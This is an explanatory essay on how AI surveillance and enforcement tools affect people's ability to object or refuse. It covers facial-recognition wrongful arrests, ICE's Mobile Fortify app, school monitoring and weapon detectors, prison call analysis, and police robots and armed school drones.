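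Someone who objects to being scanned has so far been able to take another route, since the policy is supposed to give people enough notice of where the cameras will be. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) collects reports that permanent cameras were to start scanning shoppers on Oxford Street in December 2026. These would be harder to avoid than a van parked for an afternoon, especially for people who work in the street's shops.

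### When the search starts from a photograph

Thompson's ordeal lasted half an hour, but one that begins with a mistaken database search can last months, because the police may use the result to get an arrest warrant before the suspect knows they are investigating him.

Angela Lipps is a grandmother from Tennessee. Most of this account comes from her legal complaint, as reported in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). A woman had used a fake identity card in a series of bank thefts around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the face on the card through recognition software, which returned a social media photograph of Lipps as a possible lead. Lucas Heck, a detective in Fargo, then asked for a warrant. Police arrested Lipps in July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children.

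Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota. According to her complaint, she also differed in build, facial features and tattoos from the woman on the banks' security footage. Even a correct match would have shown only whose picture was on the fake card, not who had carried it into the bank. The police had footage of the person who did.

She spent about six months in jail, partly because of the face match. Tennessee also held her for some of that time over alleged probation violations from an earlier, unrelated matter. North Dakota then set bail at $100,000, which she couldn't pay. She went free on Christmas Eve, after she and her lawyer produced bank records showing that she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. She says she had lost her home and her car by then.

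The bank records must have existed before Lipps's arrest. When she denied the accusation, she also said where she had been, which a detective could have checked with a few phone calls. She was in a much worse position to check it herself because she was being held without bail in another state.

In September 2026 she sued the city and Heck for $10 million (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). The city denies all her allegations and has asked a judge to dismiss the case for good (Electric 94.9, 2026, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*). But Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, had told reporters in March that there were "investigative errors" in her case and that officers should not have used the facial recognition tool.

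### When the match defeats the alibi

Robert Dillon told police in Florida that he had been more than 300 miles away when a man tried to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The police used a facial recognition match to undermine his alibi, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, which reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. The authorities later cleared him. In the American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Dillon's lawyers accuse the police of letting an error-prone system "stand in for an investigation".

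A match and an alibi can't both be right, and which one to believe depends on how reliable each is. Here the police seem to have misjudged the match. An officer's notes recorded a "93% match". According to Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search*, Dillon complains that this figure misled people, because such a score measures how similar two images are, not how likely someone is to have committed a crime.

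A match score can be very different from the chance that the police have the right man. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one stranger in 100,000 would score 93% against a particular photograph. A database of ten million people would then contain about a hundred strangers who score that high, and at most one culprit. Without other evidence, each of them would have about a 1% chance of being the right man, so the police would have good reason to check an alibi that put him 300 miles away.

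*The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) opens with Robert Williams telling police in Detroit, "No, this is not me." They had arrested him in front of his family in January 2020 after matching him to security footage from a shop. They held him overnight before showing him the two images, so he couldn't point out the mistake until the next day.

Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking in February 2023. She spent ten hours in jail. Somebody could have asked the victim whether the carjacker was visibly pregnant. Facial recognition software had matched Woodruff to the suspect, and the victim had also picked her photograph from a line-up. The victim's choice was only partly independent of the match, because the software selects people who resemble the suspect and an honest witness may well pick the same person for the same reason. Evidence of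 a different kind, such as where she was at the time, would have tested the match better than the line-up did.

### What American judges have said

In the United States, a detective who wants an arrest warrant has to show a judge probable cause to believe that the suspect committed the crime. The suspect isn't there to object. In New York, a hospital patient's objection can force a hearing before doctors treat him, but a suspect generally learns of the case against him when the police arrive to arrest him. His chances of avoiding arrest therefore depend on what the detective tells the judge.

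Alain Vizcay Osorio spent time in jail in Kentucky after a face match linked him to an attempt to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith let the case go ahead (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests that rest on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

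The judge also thought there was good reason to believe that nobody would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. He refused, at this stage, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued unless they broke clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. A ruling this early in a case takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so Osorio still has to prove them. One trial judge's decision also doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

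Woodruff's case had the opposite outcome. In 2025 Judge Judith Levy found her arrest and time in jail "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed her suit against a Detroit officer, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). The line-up is one obvious difference between the two cases. If that difference was decisive, police could satisfy Meredith's rule by adding a little weak evidence to a match. Detroit did change its rules on facial recognition because of Woodruff's arrest and one other.

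Many departments already have a sensible written rule. Osorio's complaint says that Florence, where Kilmer works, treats a match only as a lead for investigators to follow up, and Jacksonville Beach's policy was similar. But Dillon's lawyers say that officers there had no clear instructions on how to check a lead. Telling a busy detective that a match is "only a lead" achieves little unless someone also tells him how to check it, for example by finding out where the person was on the day of the crime. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, which would at least involve judges in checking them.

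### Mobile Fortify

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of a government privacy document, the agent photographs a person's face and sends the image to a matching service run by the border agency, Customs and Border Protection. If that finds no match, the agent can capture the person's fingerprints with the phone's camera and search the government's main biometric database. The government keeps the photographs and fingerprints for 15 years, even if they match nothing, and agents may collect them from American citizens as well as foreigners.

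The privacy document says that ICE "does not provide the opportunity for individuals to decline or consent", so objecting to the scan has no effect. That is not unusual in law enforcement. The Met also scans passers-by in London without asking for their agreement, but it at least deletes the template of anyone who doesn't match.

An objection to the result may have no effect either. In 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that a match in the Mobile Fortify app is a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status. He said an agent may ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate. The privacy group EPIC (2025) cites similar reporting in a coalition's call for ICE to stop using the app. The homeland security department would neither confirm nor deny its law enforcement methods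 when reporters asked about ICE's use of facial recognition.

An agent could reasonably ask for more than a birth certificate. It has no photograph, so it proves that a certain person was born in a certain place, but not that the holder is that person. A rule that a match is definitive goes much further, because no evidence could then be enough. In the illustrative example, it would be like telling officers to ignore all identification and act as though the 53% chance of a mistake were zero.

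The app may identify the wrong person, or it may identify the right person but pull up a record that is wrong or out of date, for example because she has since become a citizen. Better face matching would not fix errors in the record, and the person it describes is the most likely to notice them.

WIRED reported in February 2026 that ICE had used Mobile Fortify 100,000 times, and that the app can't reliably verify who people are. The government has since been extending the technology to local police who help with immigration enforcement. In June 2026 it emerged that a version of the app, probably Mobile Fortify under another name, could go to more than 1,000 state and local agencies. It was unclear whether anyone could challenge a mistaken match.

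### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

Police stops can also start with software that looks for guns rather than faces. In October 2025, armed police handcuffed a 16-year-old, Taki Allen, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after software mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun. The school district uses software from a company called Omnilert to search images from 7,000 school cameras for guns. The Baltimore Banner and Tsui and Sottile, in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, describe that Monday evening in fairly close detail.

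1. Allen has finished football practice and is outside the school with friends, eating. A camera catches him holding the bag, with "two hands and one finger out", as he later described it, and the software flags it as a possible gun.
2. Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image and agree that it seems to show a gun. Within seconds they forward it to the district's safety team, with a short video and the camera's location.
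3. At around 7 p.m. the alert reaches the school's administrators. The district's central security office sees it too.
4. Staff in the security office review the alert, confirm that there is no weapon and cancel it.
5. Kate Smith, the principal, doesn't realise that they have cancelled it. She tells the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the county police.
6. A few minutes after Allen finishes his snack, about eight police cars pull up by his count. Officers point guns at him and order him to the ground. He thinks, "Me?"
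7. They handcuff and search him and find no weapon, only the crisp packet. They show him the picture that started it all.

Omnilert's staff and the district's staff both reviewed this alert before the police arrived, and they disagreed. Omnilert's staff thought they saw a gun, and the company said afterwards that the image still looks like one to most people. Allen, who has also seen the image, said it "looked like a bag of chips". The district's staff quickly and correctly decided that there was no gun, and someone with the power to cancel the alert did so. Human review worked to that extent, but the cancellation didn't reach everyone who had received the alert.

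Omnilert said that "the process functioned as intended", since its job was to show a possible threat to a person quickly. This is true of the company's part, but judging each part separately misses how the whole process failed. The alert went to several people at once, any of whom could start a police response, and if one of them called it off, that didn't stop the others. A simple fix would be to send each cancellation to everyone who got the original alert, and to have the school's officer confirm that an alert is still active before calling for armed backup.

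Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert's alerts only to its security team, which reviews them before involving the police. Jason Stoddard, who runs that team, said that it had had no false positives and that principals "are not security experts". In most cases he can send a principal the picture, ask who the pupil is and speak to the parents, for instance if a child has been playing with a toy gun. Checking first will sometimes delay the response by a minute, and people could die in that time if a gun is real, but at Kenwood the check was already finished.

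Allen had less chance to object than anyone else in these cases, including Thompson, who could at least argue with the officers for half an hour. The Banner reports that Allen had put the empty bag in his pocket, although he told a television station that police found it on the ground. Either way, showing it to them could have cleared up the mistake, but reaching for it with guns pointed at him might have got him shot. "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?" he said.

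County police said their officers had responded proportionately to the information they had. That may be so, because they had a report of a person with a weapon, and nobody had told them that the district's own staff had already looked and found none. The school system has since said it expects administrators to deal directly with the central security office when there is an alert. Allen told the Banner that he still felt comfortable going to school but would stay indoors after practice.

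## Can pupils and prisoners refuse AI monitoring?

Taki Allen didn't choose the cameras that mistook his crisps for a gun, and he couldn't have avoided them by staying away, because Maryland law requires children his age to go to school. Prisoners have even less say in where they spend the day. So if a school or prison reports that people agreed to its monitoring, we need to know what would have happened to anyone who refused.

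A person consents freely only if she can refuse without losing something she ought to have anyway. A patient who turns down an operation may die of her illness, but the surgeon doesn't add a penalty. Prisoners and pupils can also refuse, but the institution decides what they lose by refusing. A prisoner who won't let the prison record his phone call can't make the call, and a pupil who rejects the rules for her school laptop may be unable to do her homework.

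A choice can be worth having even if nearly everyone would choose the same option. A man serving a lawful sentence gains such a choice when he is allowed to go home early if he wears an electronic tag. His agreement means more than a parent's signature on a school consent form that every family signs in September.

Some official bodies doubt that people under supervision can consent. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5* (2024) sets out principles for AI in prisons and probation across its 46 member countries but doesn't mention consent. The Council's draft commentary, the *Explanatory Report to Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)XX* (2024), explains that prison and probation services have so much more power than offenders that consent is not, in principle, an appropriate legal basis for processing offenders' data. Ireland's Probation Service likewise asks for consent only in very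 limited circumstances.

Prisoners benefit when a prison can't rely on their consent, because the prison then has to show that a monitoring system is necessary and proportionate rather than just produce signed consent forms. The disadvantage is that prisoners can't stop the system by refusing to sign.

### From a pupil's account to the police

Thousands of American school districts use software that monitors what pupils write on school accounts and devices, according to the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025). Roughly 1,500 districts use software from the company Gaggle, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025).

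Gaggle's algorithm looks for signs of bullying, self-harm or violence, including when a pupil logs in from home. It sends a screenshot of anything suspicious to a reviewer at the company. If the reviewer thinks it may be serious, the company alerts the school, by phone if the danger seems immediate. If nobody answers, the company may ask the police to check on the pupil. Otherwise the school's staff decide whether to talk to her, ring her parents or call the police.

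Staff sometimes have little discretion. Since 2023, Tennessee law has required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. That August, classmates teased a 13-year-old girl there about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she answered with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle monitored the chat, which was tied to their school email, and police arrested her that morning.

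Her parents say in a lawsuit that officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and that she couldn't speak to her parents until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Her mother agrees that the joke was wrong, but says anyone who read the conversation could see it was not a threat. Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, said the school had not used the product as intended, and he wished it had been "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". A teacher could have taken a few minutes to ask the girl and her friends what she meant.

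Pupils often don't realise that anyone is reading what they write, according to Shahar Pasch, a Florida lawyer who represents some of them. Deleting a message may not stop it from being flagged. At a school in West Palm Beach, a 16-year-old reporter for the school newspaper learned that two students had typed something threatening about a teacher and then deleted it. Monitoring software called Lightspeed Alert had already detected it, and "they were taken away like five minutes later".

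### How often the alerts are wrong

The companies do not publish their false alert rates, so the public evidence comes from the few districts that have released counts. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle sent more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them nonissues, and more than 200 were false alarms about homework. Natasha Torkzaban says the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

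Pupils in Lawrence also tried to prove an alert wrong. Staff called members of a photography class to the principal's office because Gaggle had flagged their work for nudity. The system had automatically deleted the photographs from their school accounts, so only pupils who had kept copies on their own devices could show that there was nothing wrong with the pictures. Deleting flagged work removes the evidence that pupils need to object. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

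In Vancouver, Washington, nearly 2,200 pupils, about a tenth of the district, were the subject of an alert in a single year. Polk County in Florida has more than 100,000 pupils, but its school safety programme reported fewer than 500 alerts in four years. The gap is probably due to Polk's programme counting only serious alerts, rather than to its pupils being so much less troubled. Polk's alerts led to 72 cases, about one for every seven alerts, in which the authorities sent a child to hospital under the Baker Act, a state law that permits involuntary mental health examinations.

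Some of those 72 children may have been in real danger. But Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, says a very high number of children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging rather than helpful.

### The duty to keep children safe

Schools can reply that they are responsible for the children in their buildings. If a pupil writes about suicide on a school laptop and then kills herself, her parents will ask why nobody read it. Officials in Lawrence say that Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If a false alert leads to a ten-minute talk with a counsellor, a school could reasonably accept hundreds of them to save one life. Chele Pierce, a counsellor in Vancouver, sees some value in false alerts because they let her meet pupils she doesn't know.

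A false alert can lead to a ten-minute conversation or a night in a cell, depending on what adults do next. The duty of care is a good reason to look into a worrying message, but it gives little support for sending the police before anyone has asked what the message meant.

The benefits are also uncertain. Most of the evidence that monitoring saves lives comes from officials' accounts, and some of the pupils in those accounts might have told a friend or a teacher anyway. Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that the software measurably lowers suicide rates or reduces violence. Monitoring could make things worse if pupils stop writing down what they feel because they know it will be read.

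Storing the alerts also risks exposing them. When reporters asked Vancouver's schools for records, the schools mistakenly sent them almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted documents. The files had no password, so anyone with the link could have read them, according to The Independent. Even pupils who are glad that a counsellor noticed their distress could object to such exposure.

### A bedroom in Cleveland

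Universities use similar technology to catch cheats. When a student sits an exam at home, software such as Respondus Monitor or Honorlock records her through her webcam and uses AI to flag suspicious behaviour. Before the exam starts, the software or a human invigilator may also instruct her to sweep the camera around the room. The EU has banned a related technology, emotion recognition, from schools, with some exceptions.

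Aaron Ogletree, a chemistry student, objected twice to having his room scanned before exams. In January 2021 he disputed a line in his course syllabus that allowed the scans, and his professor removed it. On the morning of an exam that February, the testing office told him it would check his surroundings anyway. He replied that he had confidential tax documents lying around and no time to put them away. When the invigilator asked him to scan his bedroom, he complied. The scan took less than a minute, other students could see it, and a contractor kept the recording.

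In *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), Judge J. Philip Calabrese of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio held that the scan was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by public bodies. The university had argued that Ogletree was free to refuse. It relied on *Wyman v. James* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that a caseworker's visit to a mother on welfare was not a search, partly because her benefits would "merely" stop if she refused. For a family with no other income, losing benefits would probably be more serious than that word suggests.

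Judge Calabrese distinguished that case because welfare officials had applied one rule to everybody, while Cleveland State left scans to the discretion of professors and invigilators, and nobody could tell a student what would happen if he refused. The invigilator testified that if Ogletree had refused, she would have let him take the exam and told his professor about the refusal. Ogletree also said that his health kept him from taking exams on campus. The judge accepted that preventing cheating was a legitimate aim and that the scan was minimally intrusive. But the university had offered little evidence that scans worked, and a student could easily hide notes in the next room.

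The university also pointed out that no other student had ever objected. Calabrese replied that other people's acquiescence didn't make Ogletree's expectation of privacy unreasonable. But he limited the injunction to Ogletree, partly because nothing showed that the other students had not consented.

That order forbids the university to scan Ogletree's room unless it offers him a reasonable alternative or he expressly consents. This is a sensible rule for many kinds of monitoring, because a student who can sit the exam some other way has a real choice about the camera. The order doesn't restrict AI proctoring itself, and Ogletree's side had suggested software that detects suspicious movement as one alternative to a scan.

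Both sides appealed to the Sixth Circuit U.S. Court of Appeals (2022), which closed the case in December 2023. Calabrese's ruling, like the Kentucky ruling in Osorio's case, doesn't bind other courts.

### When the parents agree and the teenager doesn't

A sixteen-year-old pupil would have had a weaker case than Ogletree. Calabrese stressed that Ogletree was an adult who had enrolled by choice, unlike minors whom the law compels to attend school. Under a line of Supreme Court decisions, those pupils have a lesser privacy interest because the school has temporary custody of them. Compulsory attendance therefore makes a pupil's consent doubtful and also reduces her protection if she refuses.

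This is because a school stands in for parents while their children are in its care. That is reasonable up to a point, but a school that claims parental authority should also respond as a parent would, and few parents who found the Tennessee girl's joke would have called the police.

A real parent's agreement carries more weight, since parents know their child and have to live with the result. But the software reads the teenager's messages, and it may find things she has kept from her parents for good reason. Someone who types "Why does my boyfriend hit me?" into a school laptop has a strong interest in who sees the question, and so does a boy writing about violence at home. The main American law on children's online privacy doesn't help them. It covers only children under 13, and although it requires a parent's consent, regulators let schools give that consent on the parents' behalf for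 educational purposes.

Parents' agreement may give a school enough authority to monitor a teenager, but it doesn't answer the teenager's objection. In medicine, doctors are supposed to seek an older child's assent even though her parents decide. A school could do something similar by telling pupils plainly what the software reads, asking them who should see an alert first, and not monitoring private journals unless there is a specific reason for concern.

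In Lawrence, Kansas, student journalists and artists sued the school district in 2025, alleging that Gaggle subjected them to unconstitutional surveillance. In their one success so far, a federal judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of their legal fees for breaking the state's open records law, according to Schneider (2026) in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*. The court has not yet decided whether the monitoring was lawful.

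Sometimes the school itself has little freedom to refuse. In November 2026, students, teachers and parents in Chicago protested against a Google policy that let schools use Google Search only if they also switched on AI features such as Gemini. Parents from eight states then sued to remove Gemini from Google's education products, according to Education Week's *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026). The lawsuit is about compulsory AI tools rather than surveillance, though the lawyers' statement, Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), lists privacy among the harms. If a school has to take the whole package, its acceptance is weak evidence that the package is good for pupils.

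### Scanners at the school door

More than 800 American schools have had pupils walk through scanners made by Evolv, which sold them as an AI-powered improvement on metal detectors. In November 2024 the FTC, the American consumer protection regulator, accused the company of making false claims about them. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. Officials turned up the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. The scanners also flagged laptops, binders and water bottles. According to the complaint, quoted by the digital rights group EFF, they could detect only metal.

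New York City tested Evolv's scanners in its subway in 2024. heise online's *US regulator* reports 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms, twelve knives and no guns. If the knives account for all the correct alarms, about nine alarms in ten were wrong.

This kind of error is easy to correct. A pupil can open her bag and show the laptop, and the queue moves on, which is much better than having armed police arrive. But she can't refuse the search without missing school, and false alarms over binders lead to many more searches.

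Under the settlement, Evolv had to stop making unsupported claims and let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The choice went to the schools because they were the customers Evolv had allegedly misled. Pupils got a say only if their school asked them. NYU's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* reports that many schools kept the scanners and said they were satisfied. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that some Utah schools had problems with the scanners, while others valued them as a deterrent. Deterrence counts in the scanners' favour, but ordinary metal detectors also deter people and cost about a fifth as much.

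### Who is listening to prisoners' calls?

American prisons have long recorded phone calls but never had enough staff to listen to most of them, a limit that AI removes. In December 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that Securus Technologies, one of the main prison phone companies, had trained AI models on its archive of recorded calls, including one model trained on seven years of calls from Texas prisons. Its president, Kevin Elder, said the company was piloting tools that search calls for signs that someone is planning a crime. The software flags suspicious passages for people to review.

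Prisons have reasons to monitor prisoners' calls. Prisoners have used phones to threaten witnesses and arrange drug deliveries, and prisons are responsible for the safety of people who can't get away from one another. In 2002 the European Court of Human Rights held that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life of Christopher Edwards, whose cellmate killed him in Chelmsford prison. This was partly because officials hadn't passed on what they already knew about the cellmate, a failure that more monitoring wouldn't have fixed. Still, a governor who ignored a tool that could have revealed a planned attack would struggle to justify that to the victim's family. Securus said its monitoring had helped disrupt trafficking and gang activity, but gave the magazine no example of a crime that the new models had uncovered.

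A prisoner's mother has committed no crime and is not in custody, but the prison also records her when she talks to her son on the phone. A message tells her about the recording, and she can refuse it only by hanging up. Bianca Tylek, who runs the campaign group Worth Rises, calls this "coercive consent". She also points out that being told a call is recorded is not the same as being told that a company may train AI on it.

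Security might justify scanning a prisoner's call for a planned assault, but it doesn't obviously justify using the call to build a product for sale to other prisons. The Council of Europe's recommendation would allow personal data to be reused only for the purpose for which it was first collected. The recommendation has no force in Texas, but its principle is good, and a prison could follow it by letting people refuse to have their calls used for training while still being allowed to make them.

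Prisoners and their families often pay for the monitoring as well. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone companies, capped the price of calls at 6 to 12 cents a minute. In October 2025 it voted to raise the caps to 10 to 18 cents, according to Prison Legal News' *FCC Votes For Dramatic Hike to Prison Phone Call Rates*. The commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, said the calculation behind the earlier caps had left out security costs such as monitoring, as quoted in Criminal Legal News' *FCC head changes his mind making inmates calls pricier*.

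Six states, including California and New York, pay for all calls from their prisons. When Massachusetts started doing this, calls more than doubled, so the price had been keeping many families from talking. A Worth Rises report from June 2026, covered by Prison Phone Justice, found that free calls had saved prisoners and their families more than $600 million. Free calls spare families the insult of paying for their own surveillance, but those who dislike it still can't refuse it.

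### Risk scores and tags

A risk score estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, from facts such as his age and criminal record. Staff may use it to decide how closely to supervise him or which courses to offer. He can object to an error in his record, and somebody can check it, but the prediction is much harder to challenge. A man whom the police have wrongly matched to a photograph may be able to prove where he was, but nobody can prove in advance that he won't commit a crime. If 40 in 100 people with his score reoffend, a prisoner may sincerely promise to be one of the other 60, but staff who keep him locked up because of the score can't find out whether he would have kept that promise.

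The Council of Europe's recommendation deals with this by limiting how services use scores. They should use them only to manage risk, and a qualified professional should make the decision. The draft commentary adds that staff should update scores as people change and use them to plan support, not just to justify restrictions. Prisoners who can't disprove a prediction would then at least have a way to change their score.

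Under the recommendation, AI should not replace face-to-face meetings between staff and offenders or in-person medical care by professionals. Face-to-face contact makes it easier to object, because a prisoner is more likely to tell an officer he knows that the monitoring is distressing him than to file a form. The recommendation also calls for human review and an effective complaint mechanism when a decision based on AI affects someone's human rights. The draft commentary counts prisoners' relatives, visitors and lawyers among those affected, so a prisoner's mother could complain about the analysis of her calls.

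The draft also says that prisons should not put ordinary cells under AI surveillance unless there is an acute danger of self-harm or violence. On paper, that gives a convicted prisoner more protection than Miss B had in her hospital bedroom, but the recommendation isn't binding. It was drafted at a good time, before most European prison services had started using AI.

Electronic tags already raise automatic alarms when a wearer seems to have broken curfew. The wearer may have a good explanation, such as a flat battery or a night in casualty, so the recommendation requires regular human control, and the draft says people should be able to correct the system's mistakes. It also says services should not tag more people merely because AI makes tagging easier. An offender's agreement to wear a tag doesn't settle what the tag may be used to do. The draft advises against devices that could remotely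 immobilise someone on probation, and says that letting software trigger one automatically should be "absolutely forbidden".

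## May a machine use force on someone who resists?

The Council of Europe's drafters were right to be stricter about software that immobilises people than about staff who do it remotely, because it matters a lot how much of the decision to use force a person still makes.

In the cases known so far, an operator watching a video feed makes the entire decision to use force, and the robot or drone carries out the command. American police have killed a man this way, and Florida schools now have drones that can pepper-spray people. *Policing Police Robots* (Joh, 2016) describes the Chinese AnBot, which could patrol on its own but needed an operator's command before it grabbed anyone or used its "electrically charged riot control tool".

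Software could instead recommend force and leave the decision to a person. No police force, prison or school appears to use a system that does this explicitly. Gun detectors come closest. An alert from one led officers to point their guns at Taki Allen. The alert didn't include a recommendation to do that, but armed police hardly need one when they hear that someone has a gun. Joh also warns that keeping a person involved may mean little if that person can't tell how the machine reached its conclusion.

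There is no sign that any of these institutions has an AI system that uses force unaided. Much simpler machines have done so for decades. Some California prisons, for example, have electric fences that can kill anyone who touches them. A prisoner can stay safe by keeping away from the fence, but he could not be sure of staying safe from a system that chose whom to shock.

### A robot has no life to defend

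In *Police Robots Could Reduce the Use of Deadly Force*, Welinder quotes a police chiefs' association that defines force as the effort needed "to compel compliance by an unwilling subject". On that definition, a person who physically resists gives the police a reason to use more force.

English law allows carers to restrain someone only in proportion to the harm they are preventing. American police may use force that is "objectively reasonable", and deadly force if a suspect threatens serious physical harm to the officer or to others. Courts judge the force from the position of a reasonable officer on the scene, who may be frightened and have a fraction of a second to decide. An officer who shoots a man reaching for his phone may therefore have acted lawfully, if a reasonable officer could have thought he was reaching for a gun.

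Joh points out that this reasoning fits robots badly, because a robot isn't afraid and nobody dies if a suspect smashes it. She argues that if the law treats a robot as property, it shouldn't be allowed to defend itself against a person, even on police duty. She doesn't think courts will necessarily see robots that way, and she considers whether a robot might use proportionate, nonlethal force to save itself from destruction. There seems to be little reason to allow this. If a frightened boy breaks a drone with a chair, the police lose only equipment and can deal with him later.

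Officers often justify force as self-defence, so losing that justification would matter. A robot can't claim it, and neither can an operator steering the robot from another building, because the operator isn't in danger. But police can still use force to protect somebody else or to make a lawful arrest, and a robot could help with both.

### Would a robot use less force?

A machine can wait before using force because it isn't at risk of injury or death. After the Dallas killing, Welinder argued that police robots may reduce the need for deadly force by making some threats less immediate and helping to calm confrontations.

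Suppose that in 20 separate confrontations, a person refuses to put down what they are holding, and that one of the 20 is about to attack. An officer who waits before using force risks her life, but police who send in a drone instead risk only the drone. The drones in Florida's schools cost about $3,000 each, according to *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (Prieur, 2025). Even if the attacker always destroyed the drone, waiting would cost the police an average of $150 per confrontation, which is too little to justify pepper-spraying 19 harmless people.

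Police have already used a drone to avoid a shooting. In June 2026, Sacramento County sheriff's officials said their deputies had disarmed a suspect with a magnet carried by a drone (*California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet to Disarm Suspect During Standoff*, 2026).

The argument for waiting works only if nobody else is in danger, and it assumes that police will use robots only where they would otherwise have used officers. Stanley (2016), in *The Use of Killer Robots By Police*, worries most about overuse, because robots make deadly force easier and less risky for the police. Like the Columbia ethics consultants, police may hold back when force would be difficult or dangerous. If robots halved the injuries per use of force, but police used force three times as often, total injuries would rise by 50%.

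Weapons that police call nonlethal can kill. Joh cites at least 48 deaths in 2015 in incidents where American police used Tasers. An operator who thinks a machine can only stun people may use it too readily.

### Dallas, San Francisco and Axon

In July 2016 Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas and wounded several more. During the standoff, police attached a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb disposal robot, sent the robot to him and detonated the explosive. According to Joh, this was the first time American police had deliberately killed someone with a robot. The robot couldn't make decisions and wasn't designed to hurt people.

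The police chief, David Brown, said his officers "saw no other option". The robot spared them from approaching a man who had killed five of their colleagues, but it also ended the standoff sooner than waiting would have. Welinder thought there was too little information to say whether deadly force was necessary. In any case, a robot armed only with a pound of explosive can't use a small amount of force, even if its operator is calm.

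In late November 2022, San Francisco's supervisors approved a policy that let police kill with remote-controlled robots in emergencies (Har and Lauer, *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'*, 2022). Only a few senior officers could authorise this, and only if other tactics had failed or seemed bound to fail. The following week, after a public outcry, the supervisors barred lethal use while a committee reconsidered it.

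Earlier that year, Axon, which makes Tasers, had proposed putting them on drones. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, announced the plan less than ten days after a gunman killed 19 pupils and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). A human operator would make every decision to use force and take "legal and moral responsibility" for it, Government Fleet reported. Nine of the 13 members of Axon's AI ethics board still resigned over the proposal, and the company paused it, according to Police Magazine.

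The board worried that the drones would stun innocent pupils or that hackers would abuse them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026). An operator's promise to accept responsibility prevents neither, though it may help a wrongly stunned pupil sue afterwards.

### The drones at Deltona High School

Another company has since put armed drones in schools. In November 2025 Florida chose three districts for a $557,000 pilot, and Deltona High School, near Orlando, was the first to install the system. In July 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer counted at least nine schools in Florida, Georgia and Colorado that were due to get the drones. News reports use two names for the manufacturer, which is based in Austin, Texas: Campus Guardian Angel and Mithril Defense.

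The drones sit in boxes in the corridors. When a teacher presses a panic button, pilots in Austin fly them, using their cameras and a digital model of the building to look for the attacker. The company aims to reach him within 15 seconds. Justin Marston, its chief executive, told Prieur that a drone starts with a siren and an order to drop the gun, lie down and surrender. If the person doesn't surrender, the pilot uses pepper spray. If that doesn't stop him, the pilot can fly the drone into him at 50 or 60 miles an hour, which Marston compares to being hit with a baseball bat.

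The case for using force is about as strong as it gets when a gunman is shooting at children. He has no reasonable complaint about pepper spray, and the drone's pilot is defending other people, so it doesn't matter that the drone has no life of its own to protect. Waiting would also be a terrible mistake. Marston says most of the shooting happens in the first two minutes, and in Uvalde the police took over an hour to enter the classroom.

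It is much less clear whether the drones would work. By the summer of 2026, nobody had used them in a real school shooting. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) reports that they can break some windows but can't get through a closed door unless someone opens it. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that several teachers often press their buttons at once, which makes it hard to locate a gunman before he moves on.

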